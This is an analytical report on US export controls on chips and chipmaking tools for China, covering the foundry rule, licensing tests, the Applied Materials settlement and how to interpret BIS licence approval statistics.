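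JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that under the first condition, an "approved" or "authorized" designer could vouch that its chip fell below the limits. The other two conditions depended on counting transistors, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. Either the foundry checked the chip itself, or a packaging company approved by Washington confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. There were 24 approved packagers worldwide, six of them South Korean. Small designers without approved status were the main users of these two routes.

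The limit of 30 billion transistors is well below what a large AI processor needs. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, has 54 billion. The limit was due to rise as ordinary chips grew denser, reaching 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Foundries also had to vet and report on some customers, and BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List in a companion rule, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

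Accounts differ on whether the rule was enforced. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Miller Chevalier says that the May announcement concerned a different measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the foundry rule stayed in effect. Miller Chevalier's account fits the record better, because in April 2026 BIS (2026) moved the foundry rule's deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December, which would have made little sense if it had abandoned the rule. In his letter, Moolenaar makes the narrower complaint that the announcement left foundries unsure whether they could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

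Even under the rule, a Chinese designer could use the transistor count to get chips made at advanced nodes. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026. It adds that Reuters could not verify how those chips came to be made.

#### The tightening of 19 November 2026

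The November rule removed both transistor-counting routes for designers that are based in China or have their ultimate parent company there. It did the same for designers from Russia and other countries of concern, and from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design to keep each chip under the limit and having it made in South Korea or Taiwan. The route through an approved designer remains, but the Straits Times reports that Washington's list of approved designers includes no company from mainland China.

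TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Its Chinese customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Samsung also paused some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers, but the amount affected is unknown.

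The rule also covers phone chips, because a designer can no longer avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip is not for AI. An industry source quoted by 박 expected Washington to license consumer phone chips but warned that the delay could badly disrupt production. The rule's first visible effect may therefore be on phones.

Front companies in countries outside the affected groups are a likely gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that whether a designer loses the routes depends on where it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A designer in one of these other countries can still use them if it hides its Chinese owner well enough. TSMC seems to expect such attempts, since its new guidance calls for checks on major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes.

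The same rule also covered renting computing power, a third way to get it. Chinese companies could legally use restricted chips in data centres abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

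### Where the controls loosened

BIS reversed or suspended several measures in 2025 and 2026, often during talks with Beijing. In late May 2025 it sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, restricting their sales to China. Until then, most Chinese designers could buy the software freely. BIS withdrew the restrictions in early July as part of a trade deal, and sales resumed. Enforcement continued, and later that month Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports to a Chinese military university that had bought under another name. The company faced penalties of $140 million.

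Controls on finished chips followed a similar course. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and by August BIS was granting such licences. In January 2026 it went further. Applications to sell the much more powerful H200 and comparable chips to China had faced a presumption of denial, but BIS began to judge them case by case, provided that exporters met conditions on security, testing and production. The change did not let Chinese designers have equally powerful chips of their own made at TSMC.

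Unlike the other loosenings, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule removed controls that BIS says it never enforced. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to sort all countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that the rule also set controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The older licence requirements for China stayed in place, so the repeal should not be counted as a concession to China.

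### Whether the record is a ratchet

A ratchet turns one way and locks. The table lists the steps in order, with the looser ones marked.

| Date | Route | Step | What stayed or became legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2018 | Tools | BIS lists Fujian Jinhua | Sales to other Chinese fabs |
| May 2019 | Both | BIS lists Huawei | TSMC wafers for Huawei |
| 2019 | Tools | Dutch EUV licence lapses | All immersion DUV |
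| May and Aug 2020 | Wafers | Foreign direct product rule cuts Huawei off from TSMC | TSMC wafers for other Chinese designers |
| Dec 2020 | Tools | BIS lists SMIC | Licensed tools not unique to 10 nm; sales to other fabs |
| Oct 2022 | Both | Thresholds for fabs, limits on Americans, performance limits for chips | Most Japanese and Dutch tools; weaker chips |
| Jul and Sep 2023 | Tools | Japanese and Dutch licensing rules | Older immersion machines |
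| Oct 2023 | Both | BIS adds tools and adjusts chip limits | Older immersion machines for mature fabs; high-bandwidth memory |
| Nov 2024 | Wafers | Letter stops TSMC's 7 nm AI chips for China | Phone chips; weaker AI chips at 16 nm |
| Dec 2024 | Tools and memory | 140 listings; high-bandwidth memory | Sales to unlisted subsidiaries |
| Jan 2025 | Wafers | Foundry due-diligence rule | Chips under 30 billion transistors, once verified |
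| Apr 2025 | Chips | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Weaker chips |
| May 2025 | Software | Letters restrict design software | Use of copies already installed |
| Jul 2025 | Software | **Looser:** BIS withdraws the letters | Design software |
| Aug 2025 | Chips | **Looser:** BIS licenses the H20 | H20, with a licence |
| Sep 2025 | Both | Affiliates rule | Sales to companies less than half owned by listed parties |
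| Nov 2025 | Both | **Looser:** BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Sales to unlisted subsidiaries |
| Jan 2026 | Chips | **Looser:** case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with a licence |
| Apr 2026 | Wafers | **Looser:** more time to apply for approved-designer status | Existing routes |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Both | **Looser:** suspension of the affiliates rule extended to 10 Jan 2027 | Sales to unlisted subsidiaries |
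| 19 Nov 2026 | Wafers and computing | Transistor-counting routes end for Chinese designers; data-centre licences | 28 nm and coarser wafers; smaller amounts of rented computing |

Morrison Foerster concludes that the long-term trend is clear, although BIS has expanded its controls since 2022 "in fits and starts". That is a fair summary overall, but the routes differ. For tools and wafers, "ratchet" is close to right. BIS has corrected wording, granted exceptions and moved deadlines, but no step in the table gave China's advanced fabs back a class of tool that an earlier rule had taken away, or restored Huawei's access to TSMC.

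Restrictions on finished chips, design software and subsidiaries have been both tightened and loosened, sometimes within weeks. Miller Chevalier sees export controls increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy, when they had mainly served national security before. On that reading, a new restriction also gives the US government something to trade away. The design-software letters and the affiliates rule fit this pattern well. Older controls can be loosened too, as the H200 decision did with a chip policy dating from 2022.

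The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment, so it can suspend a control as quickly as it can impose one. In November 2026 it did both within ten days. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, which is one reason the MATCH Act would matter if it passed.

The tool thresholds and the ban on making Huawei's chips abroad are the safest restrictions to treat as fixed in a forecast of the next few years. The evidence is still thin, because it covers only eight years and three presidential terms, and Washington has not yet had to decide whether to trade away a major tool control for something it badly wants from Beijing.

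## Checking whether a particular tool may be sold

The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in its December 2024 rule that carefully calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. A seller therefore has to answer a series of questions about each tool and its buyer. A single answer can mean that a licence is required, so a tool that needs no licence for most Chinese fabs may need one for a particular fab.

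### The tool, the country, the buyer and the use

The exporter first looks for the tool on the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each type of item a code. Codes 3B001 and 3B002 include the tools that BIS considers essential to making advanced chips, and 3B991 covers many ordinary tools. BIS labels items EAR99 if they come under US export law but are not on the list. SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, most of them were 3B991 or EAR99 and needed no licence at the time.

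Whether a tool needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its code. For chipmaking tools, the most important destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS treats Macau the same way.

The seller next checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List. If it is, its entry lists the items that need a licence. SMIC's entry covers everything under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 items. BIS may also have sent the seller a letter about a particular customer.

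The exporter must then find out what the fab makes. The October 2022 test for advanced fabs is in BIS's regulation *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It covers any item under US jurisdiction, even a bolt. A seller who doesn't know which nodes the fab runs still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment and related materials, software and technology.

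The same regulation requires sellers to get a licence before sending Chinese toolmakers anything on the control list for use in making most kinds of chipmaking tool. An EAR99 valve is not on the list, so an unlisted toolmaker can generally buy one without a licence, which helps explain Washington's concern about subsystems.

### When US law covers a tool built abroad

BIS's *Part 734*, the regulation on jurisdiction, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It can also cover a tool built in another country because of its American parts or the American technology used to make it.

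Under the de minimis rule, the seller adds up the value of the tool's controlled US content, meaning content that would need a licence if sent to the same country by itself, and divides it by the value of the tool. For China, US law normally covers the tool if this share exceeds 25%. For example, a $60 million scanner (a lithography machine) with $9 million of controlled US content has a share of 15%, so this rule does not cover it. With $18 million, the share would be 30%, and the seller would have to comply with all the US rules on buyers and uses.

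For some tools the threshold is zero. In 2023 BIS set a zero threshold for older immersion scanners, but it applies only if the scanner is for making advanced logic chips and the country that first exported it does not itself control that type of scanner. The Netherlands now controls that type, so this zero threshold no longer covers Dutch scanners.

BIS has since added two zero thresholds for tools that contain certain US-origin chips. One covers many of the most advanced tools bound for China. The other covers most other types of tools if they are going to a fab that makes advanced logic or DRAM, or to a buyer whose Entity List entry is marked Footnote 5. BIS uses this marker for companies involved in advanced chip production. *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters, counts 16 such entries as of October 2026.

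The foreign direct product rule has no percentage threshold. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The versions that BIS wrote for chipmaking tools in December 2024 also cover a tool that contains a chip from such a plant. Since the leading foundries all use American tools, almost any modern machine with a controller chip meets this condition. The rules count packaging and testing as "production" of the chip, so American test equipment can be enough.

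The rule's other conditions narrow it. One version applies to the most advanced tools, whoever the Chinese buyer is. Another covers a much wider range, including most 3B991 tools, but only if the seller knows that the tool is for a Footnote 5 company or for a facility making advanced logic or DRAM. It does not mention advanced NAND. An older version applies to Huawei and covers all kinds of products. Hamamoto mentions a $300 million settlement over hard disk drives.

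The exemption for close allies applies to both tool versions. Hamamoto reports that the exclusion list has 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. A company headquartered in one of them needs no US licence under either version if it also ships the tool from there. A Japanese toolmaker that ships from a plant in Southeast Asia may therefore lose the exemption.

### American staff and licence exceptions

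Even if US law doesn't cover a tool, it may restrict the people selling it. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists types of advanced tool that Americans may not help send to China without a licence, whatever the receiving fab makes. A Dutch or Japanese seller therefore has to check whether its American employees qualify for the 2023 exemption for people who work for companies from close allies.

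Finally, the exporter checks whether the sale is covered by a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying for a licence. Exceptions rarely apply. The end-use regulation allows none for advanced fabs, and BIS guidance rules them out for Entity List buyers unless the buyer's own entry permits them. Without an exception, the exporter must apply for a licence. For advanced fabs, BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned buyers and approval for most buyers from the United States and close allies. If a foreign product outside these controls would do the same job, BIS decides case by case.

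### Three sales worked through

Suppose that ASML wants to sell an immersion scanner to a SMIC fab that makes only 28 nm and coarser chips. Because SMIC is on the Entity List, ASML needs a BIS licence if US law covers the scanner, however old the chips are. The main test is the share of controlled US content. If it is 25% or less, the de minimis rule leaves the scanner outside US law. The zero threshold for older scanners doesn't apply, because the fab makes no advanced chips and the Netherlands controls these scanners itself. The scanner almost certainly contains a chip that meets the foreign direct product test, but the exclusion for Dutch companies shipping from the Netherlands removes the licence requirement. If the US share is 25% or less, ASML therefore needs only a Dutch licence, provided that any Americans working on the sale qualify for the allowance.

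The exclusion probably applies to sales to SMIC, but a strict reader could disagree, because SMIC's listing covers every item under US jurisdiction and a scanner that meets the foreign direct product test is arguably such an item. That reading would leave the exclusion with no effect on sales to Footnote 5 companies, since all of them are on the Entity List, and BIS is unlikely to have intended that. A cautious seller could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

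If the same fab orders an American-built etching tool from Lam Research, US law covers the tool because of its origin, so nobody has to calculate percentages. Lam needs a licence to sell SMIC even an ordinary 3B991 model, which an unlisted Chinese company that makes only mature chips could buy without one. Under the policy BIS set when it listed SMIC, it decides on applications case by case unless the tool is uniquely required for chips at 10 nm or less. If the etcher is an advanced type that needs a licence for China anyway, BIS applies both policies and refuses if either requires denial. Lam could realistically hope for a licence for the ordinary model. Between 2020 and 2022, Applied Materials applied for more than 100 licences to supply SMIC and its subsidiaries. The US government therefore decides whether the fab can buy an ordinary etcher, while the Dutch government decides whether it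 can buy a scanner that is much harder to replace.

The last sale is a spare part for an immersion scanner already running at an advanced Chinese fab. If the part is of US origin, the seller needs a licence, even though the scanner arrived legally. No exception is available, and BIS will normally refuse the licence. Sending the part from a Dutch warehouse does not change this, because US-origin goods remain under US law wherever they are. Under the de minimis rule, an American module that makes up 5% of a new Dutch scanner's value can go to China as part of the scanner without bringing the scanner under US law. The rule does not exempt the same module sold separately as a spare, because the spare is 100% American.

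A Dutch or German part with little US content would normally fall outside US law, and the seller would check its own government's rules. If that part could replace the American one, BIS would also have to consider the American seller's application case by case. If a tool under US jurisdiction needed no licence when the fab bought it but would need one today, a software key that renews the right to use it also needs a licence.

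### Buying for an old fab and using the tool in a new one

The Entity List applies to companies, while the end-use test applies to facilities. SMIC's listing restricts sales to its oldest production lines as well as its newest, but not to affiliates that BIS hasn't named. Applied Materials kept shipping products to some of these affiliates after the listing, and the rule that would cover majority-owned ones is still suspended. The end-use test covers an unlisted company's advanced fab, but its mature fabs can still buy ordinary tools.

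Suppose an unlisted company has a 40 nm fab and is building a 7 nm fab. It orders ten ordinary American deposition tools for the older fab, and the seller, who knows that the fab makes only mature chips, legally ships them without a licence. A year later the company moves four of them to the new building. This is an in-country transfer, BIS's term for a change of end use or end user within a country, and US law forbids it without a licence. But the tools are already in China, and the seller's paperwork was correct on the day of sale. If the tools were Dutch and had never come under US law, the American transfer rule would not apply.

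A member of the public raised a similar problem with BIS, warning that Chinese foundries might resell equipment, or a whole production line, to a company making military products. BIS agreed in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that transfers within China were a concern. It pointed to the existing licence requirement, conditions on its licences and the Chinese import certificates that some licences require. It added that toolmakers typically have staff on site. Neither the commenter nor BIS named a case in which a tool had moved from an old fab to a new one.

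BIS's answer is most convincing for complex tools that need constant service, since the seller's engineers would probably notice if one disappeared. It is weaker for ordinary tools, because those sold without a licence are subject to no licence conditions and need no certificate. An estimate of China's advanced capacity should therefore allow for some tools sold to mature fabs ending up in advanced ones, particularly types that both use.

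### The Applied Materials settlement

The February 2026 settlement, for $252.5 million, concerned Applied Materials' ion implanters, the machines that fire charged atoms into silicon. The company admitted the conduct that BIS described. It had been making the implanters' main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping them directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions, its trade staff began planning a "dual-build" process. The Gloucester plant would start each order and send the partly built modules, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. Workers there would finish and test the equipment before it went to China.

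On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it now needed a licence to sell implanter equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager at the company told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December. Applied Materials had applied for licences, but it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors before BIS decided, and it stood to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it shipped equipment for 54 implanters through South Korea without licences. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, which brought the total value of the completed and attempted shipments to about $126 million.

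The company's trade staff had reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, which would make it eligible for the de minimis rule. They relied heavily on the number of hours worked there. When a shipment met the criteria on their checklist, they manually overrode the automatic block on sales to SMIC.

BIS answered that substantial transformation is a customs concept and is not in the export regulations. The de minimis rule applies only to foreign-made items, and it counts the value of content but not labour. BIS considered this equipment American throughout, because Applied Materials had begun making it in the United States to fill SMIC's orders and had sent virtually all the remaining parts from Massachusetts.

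Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. The order also calls it a misunderstanding, but Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) interprets the case as one where BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". The penalty was the legal maximum, which suggests that BIS did not treat the misunderstanding as much of an excuse. BIS (2026) said that the penalty was the second-highest it had ever imposed and that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible had left the company. Applied Materials must also complete two audits, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it fails to pay the penalty or complete the audits. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

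The settlement doesn't stop American companies from making foreign tools in foreign factories. BIS confined its reasoning to work abroad that used few or no foreign parts sent from outside the United States, and it did not say how many would be enough. The order treats two pieces of the same implanters, the enclosure and the factory interface, as outside US jurisdiction because the company had them made in Asia and shipped from Singapore. But manufacturing abroad avoids fewer of the controls than it did in 2021. If the buyer is a Footnote 5 company, the foreign direct product rule now covers most 3B991 tools that contain a chip made with US technology, and a company headquartered in the United States can't use the exclusion for allied toolmakers.

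## Reading licence approvals and denials

Available figures on how often BIS grants licences differ widely. CSET quotes Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that BIS had denied only 8% of licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS's totals for 2018–2023 show that exporters did not get licences for 62%, by value, of what they wanted to sell to such companies. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, so they could both be right.

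### One set of records, several rates

A denial rate depends on which outcomes count as refusals and whether larger applications get more weight. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* gives the totals for all applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. The averages and shares below are calculated from those totals.

| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Applications | Value | Average value |
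|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | $335 billion | $127 million |
| Denied, revoked or returned | 1,293 | $545 billion | $422 million |
| Total | 3,934 | $880 billion | $224 million |
| Share not approved | 33% | 62% | |

The two rates differ because the average unsuccessful application was worth more than three times as much as the average successful one. The rate by count is the better guide for a seller to how a typical application will fare. The rate by value comes closer to showing how much proposed trade BIS stopped, but the dollar figures have serious problems.

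Both rates also depend heavily on 2021. Exporters filed 5 such applications in 2018 and 1,751 in 2021, after BIS had listed Huawei and SMIC. The applications BIS decided in 2021 were worth nearly $560 billion, 64% of the six-year total. Anyone who uses the six-year rate to forecast 2027 is in effect assuming another year like 2021.

BIS combined denials, revocations and returned applications in a single figure, but the approval rate depends heavily on whether returned applications are counted. For all applications to export to China in fiscal years 2018–2022, CSET calculates an average approval rate of about 92% without returned applications and 73% with them. In round numbers, out of every 100 applications, BIS approved 73, denied 6 and returned 21. A critic who leaves out the 21 divides 73 by 79 and concludes that BIS approves nearly everything. BIS itself has included returned applications.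 In testimony reported in the South China Morning Post's *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China*, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that 69.9% of applications were approved in fiscal 2022 and the other 30.1% were denied or returned.

But BIS also returns applications that lack information or cover goods that need no licence, so a return is not always a refusal. If an exporter corrects the application and then wins approval, the record shows one return and one approval for a single sale. Counting every return as a refusal therefore overstates how much BIS blocks, while ignoring returns understates it. For China as a whole, the true share of refusals in those years was between 6% and 27%.

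The same arithmetic may explain McCaul's 8%. If returns outnumbered denials for listed companies by the same margin as for China generally, the 33% in the table would consist of about 25% returned and 8% denied. BIS has not published the split, so this shows only that the two claims could both be true.

### Sales that never reach BIS

Licence denial figures leave out sales for which no one sought a licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a company, it announces how it will review applications to supply that company. BIS says of its own data that exporters mostly apply where the policy gives them a chance of approval. CSET adds that applying is slow and expensive, so a firm that expects a refusal usually doesn't apply.

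The denial rate can fall when policy tightens, because toolmakers apply only for licences they think they might get. In an invented example, a toolmaker has 100 possible sales to listed fabs. It thinks 20 have a chance, applies for those, and gets 15 licences, so its denial rate is 25%. BIS then tightens its policy, and the toolmaker applies for only 10 licences and gets 9. Its denial rate has fallen to 10%, although the number of sales it can make has dropped from 15 to 9.

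Arms exports show the same effect. The State Department, which licenses them, denied 0.7% of applications in fiscal 2021, according to CSET, but few people would conclude from this that American arms makers are free to sell to any buyer.

The Entity List figures omit other sales too. If an exporter removes the listed company from an application before the final submission, for example by using a different intermediary, BIS leaves that application out of its totals. The figures also exclude sales that need no licence, including many sales to unlisted companies. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that BIS held off listing the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

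### Office furniture and phone chips

The applications that reach BIS cover very different goods. Under the 2020 rule on Huawei, BIS approved goods including exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors. It also approved components for treating tumours and hepatitis at a hospital belonging to Sichuan University, which is on the list.

Published licensing totals count an approval for a treadmill the same as one for an etching machine. CSET notes that BIS can clear low-sensitivity goods quickly but rarely approves highly sensitive ones, and that the published data do not separate the two. A high overall approval rate therefore does not show how often BIS refuses licences for the most advanced tools. That refusal rate could be near 100% or much lower.

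The Huawei rule also raised the dollar values because it covered foreign-made consumer goods that BIS had never regulated. In fiscal 2022, applications for China made up 12% of the worldwide number but 61% of the value ($204.8 billion of $335.9 billion). BIS also required licences for some equipment that Huawei would never receive, such as test equipment that an American company knew a foreign customer would use to make products for Huawei. The equipment and the products could appear in separate applications, so the total value may count parts of one supply chain more than once.

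The values also don't describe sales in any particular year. A licence generally lasts four years, and the exporter gives a good-faith estimate of everything it hopes to sell in that time. BIS says a substantial number of licences are never fully used. In 2021 it approved $222 billion for listed Chinese companies, far more than the $136.2 billion that chipmakers worldwide spent on equipment in 2025. Only a small part of that sum can have been for tools that exporters later delivered.

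### Applications that wait

The table omits undecided applications. But for a fab fitting out a production line, an answer that takes two years may be no better than a refusal, because the fab will have bought a Japanese or Chinese machine by then. In 2020, Applied Materials feared that SMIC would do this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average processing time of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications the bureau processed in calendar 2025. The average was 60 days in 2024, so it rose only slightly despite a 43-day government shutdown in 2025. Both averages are within the 90-day limit, but they cover all destinations, and applications for China usually take longer. Estevez reported averages of about 77 days for China and 40 for all cases in fiscal 2022.

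An average processing time for completed applications also leaves out those still waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that BIS receives 100 applications, decides 90 in 40 days each and leaves 10 untouched for a year. It reports an average of 40 days. If it clears the other 10 the following year, the reported average rises even though the backlog is gone.

Companies have reported long waits that the average doesn't show. Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* presents a survey that the US-China Business Council carried out in July 2026 and published in August. Two-thirds of companies had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. More than half said BIS took one to three months on comparable applications before the second Trump administration.

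The council represents American companies that do business in China, and it wants faster licensing. Its sample was 31 companies, most of them in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, so 31% is ten companies at most. Only 20 or 21 companies answered some questions. The shares reported for lost sales and foreign substitutes (9%, 27%, 36%, 55%, 64%, 73% and 82%) are all elevenths rounded to the nearest percent, which suggests that as few as 11 companies answered those questions. Companies with a stalled application also had more reason to take part. A wait of more than three months does not prove that BIS missed its deadline, since the 90-day clock stops for several kinds of delay.

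The timing does not fit the council's account very well either. Zheng contrasts 62 days in 2025 with 38 in 2023, but BIS's figure for 2024 was already 60, so nearly all of the rise came before Donald Trump returned to office. But if BIS has stopped deciding difficult Chinese cases, the average would not show it, because it covers only finished cases. The survey is good evidence that some applications have waited more than a year, but not of how many.

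### Sixteen licences

New licensing for companies on the Entity List almost stopped in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security granted them 16 new licences in the last nine months of the year, all for unusual situations such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. Under the Biden administration, it granted more than 2,100, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. Spread evenly over four years, 2,100 licences would be about 390 every nine months, so the new pace was about 4% of the old one.

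The comparison is partisan (the report accuses the previous administration of "rubber-stamping" applications), but a fall this large is hard to dismiss. Both numbers cover listed companies in every country, not just China.

The sixteen approvals are not enough to calculate a denial rate, because BIS does not give the number of applications or refusals. Exporters who saw the change coming may have stopped applying, which could have left BIS with very few applications to refuse.

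The effect on Chinese fabs is probably slower than one would infer from the 2025 figure, because the 16 are new licences and older ones generally stay valid for four years. A licence that BIS issued in late 2022 could have covered deliveries until late 2026 unless BIS revoked it, as it did with eight Huawei licences in early 2024. Licensed American supplies to SMIC therefore probably continued after 2025.

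### The H200 case, from request to delivery

The fullest public licensing record covers AI chips, not chipmaking tools. It is still useful because it follows the same goods, Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, from application to delivery under the case-by-case policy of January 2026.

US law normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of AI chip licence applications. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 3,444,160 requested and 879,868 approved across 21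 applications. The figures cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026.

BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips, but it had not necessarily denied the rest, since some applications may still have been pending when it dated its summary 11 May. BIS also seems to have approved smaller quantities than sellers wanted. In December 2025 Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists an approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent. The same number appears for Alibaba and ByteDance, and for AMD's sales to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, so it seems to be a limit on what one seller could supply to one buyer. If BIS did cut the 445,000 to 75,000, a count of applications would show one approval and no denials, even though Nvidia got 17% of what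 it asked for.

The 3.4 million figure is also a poor measure of demand. A seller who expects BIS to cut the quantity has a reason to ask for more, and two sellers can apply to fill the same need. Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) reports applications to export 948,950 chips to Alibaba and its subsidiaries, more than a quarter of the total.

Almost none of the approved chips moved at first.

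| As of | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2026 | Requested | 3,444,160 chips |
| 11 May 2026 | Approved | 879,868 chips, marked "Approved, not shipped" |
| 14 July 2026 | Shipped | "Very few" |
| 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's sales in the quarter | $2.4 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 chips |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia's current shipments | None |

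The July entry comes from testimony to Mast's committee by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

"Very few" was out of date by the autumn. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, as saying that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together. In August Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China that quarter, although it already held licences. Kress also announced that shipments had stopped, without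 explaining why or for how long.

The main obstacle was Beijing, which had not approved large-scale imports and was reportedly prepared to admit fewer than 200,000 chips. US conditions also complicated sales, because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to go through independent testing in the United States and incurred a 25% tariff on the way. Sales therefore stayed far below the volume Washington had approved.

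The Hong Kong stockpile is the least reliable figure in the table. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes it to two unnamed people. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, but sellers were asking Chinese buyers for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server containing eight. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or much of it came through other sellers, or the estimate is too high. The same story's claim that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips fits Nvidia's accounts much better.

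Even specialists confuse approvals with shipments. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former US official Chris McGuire objects that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" went to companies the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. That percentage is right for approvals, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips. But the records do not show who received any chips. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, so these licences do not conflict with the 16 that BIS counted in 2025. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, adds that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

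Nvidia's weaker H20 chip was an earlier case. BIS began to license it for Chinese customers in July 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended that month, though the licences had arrived only weeks before the quarter closed. For the H200, ten months passed between the first approvals and the end of the quarter in which Nvidia reported its $2.4 billion, so a forecaster should allow at least several quarters between a change in licensing policy and a change in supply.

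### What to ask for

An analyst who sees an approval or denial rate should find out which of the figures below it is based on. The right-hand column shows what appears to be public as of early December 2026.

| Figure | Why it matters | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Denials, returns and revocations, each counted separately | Returns can triple or quadruple the apparent refusal rate | Denials and returns for China as a whole; only a combined figure for Entity List companies |
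| Applications by type of item and buyer | Office furniture hides advanced tools | Only for H200-class chips |
| Quantity requested and quantity approved | An approval may cover a fraction of the request | Only for H200-class chips |
| Applications still pending, and for how long | Averages leave them out | Only through surveys |
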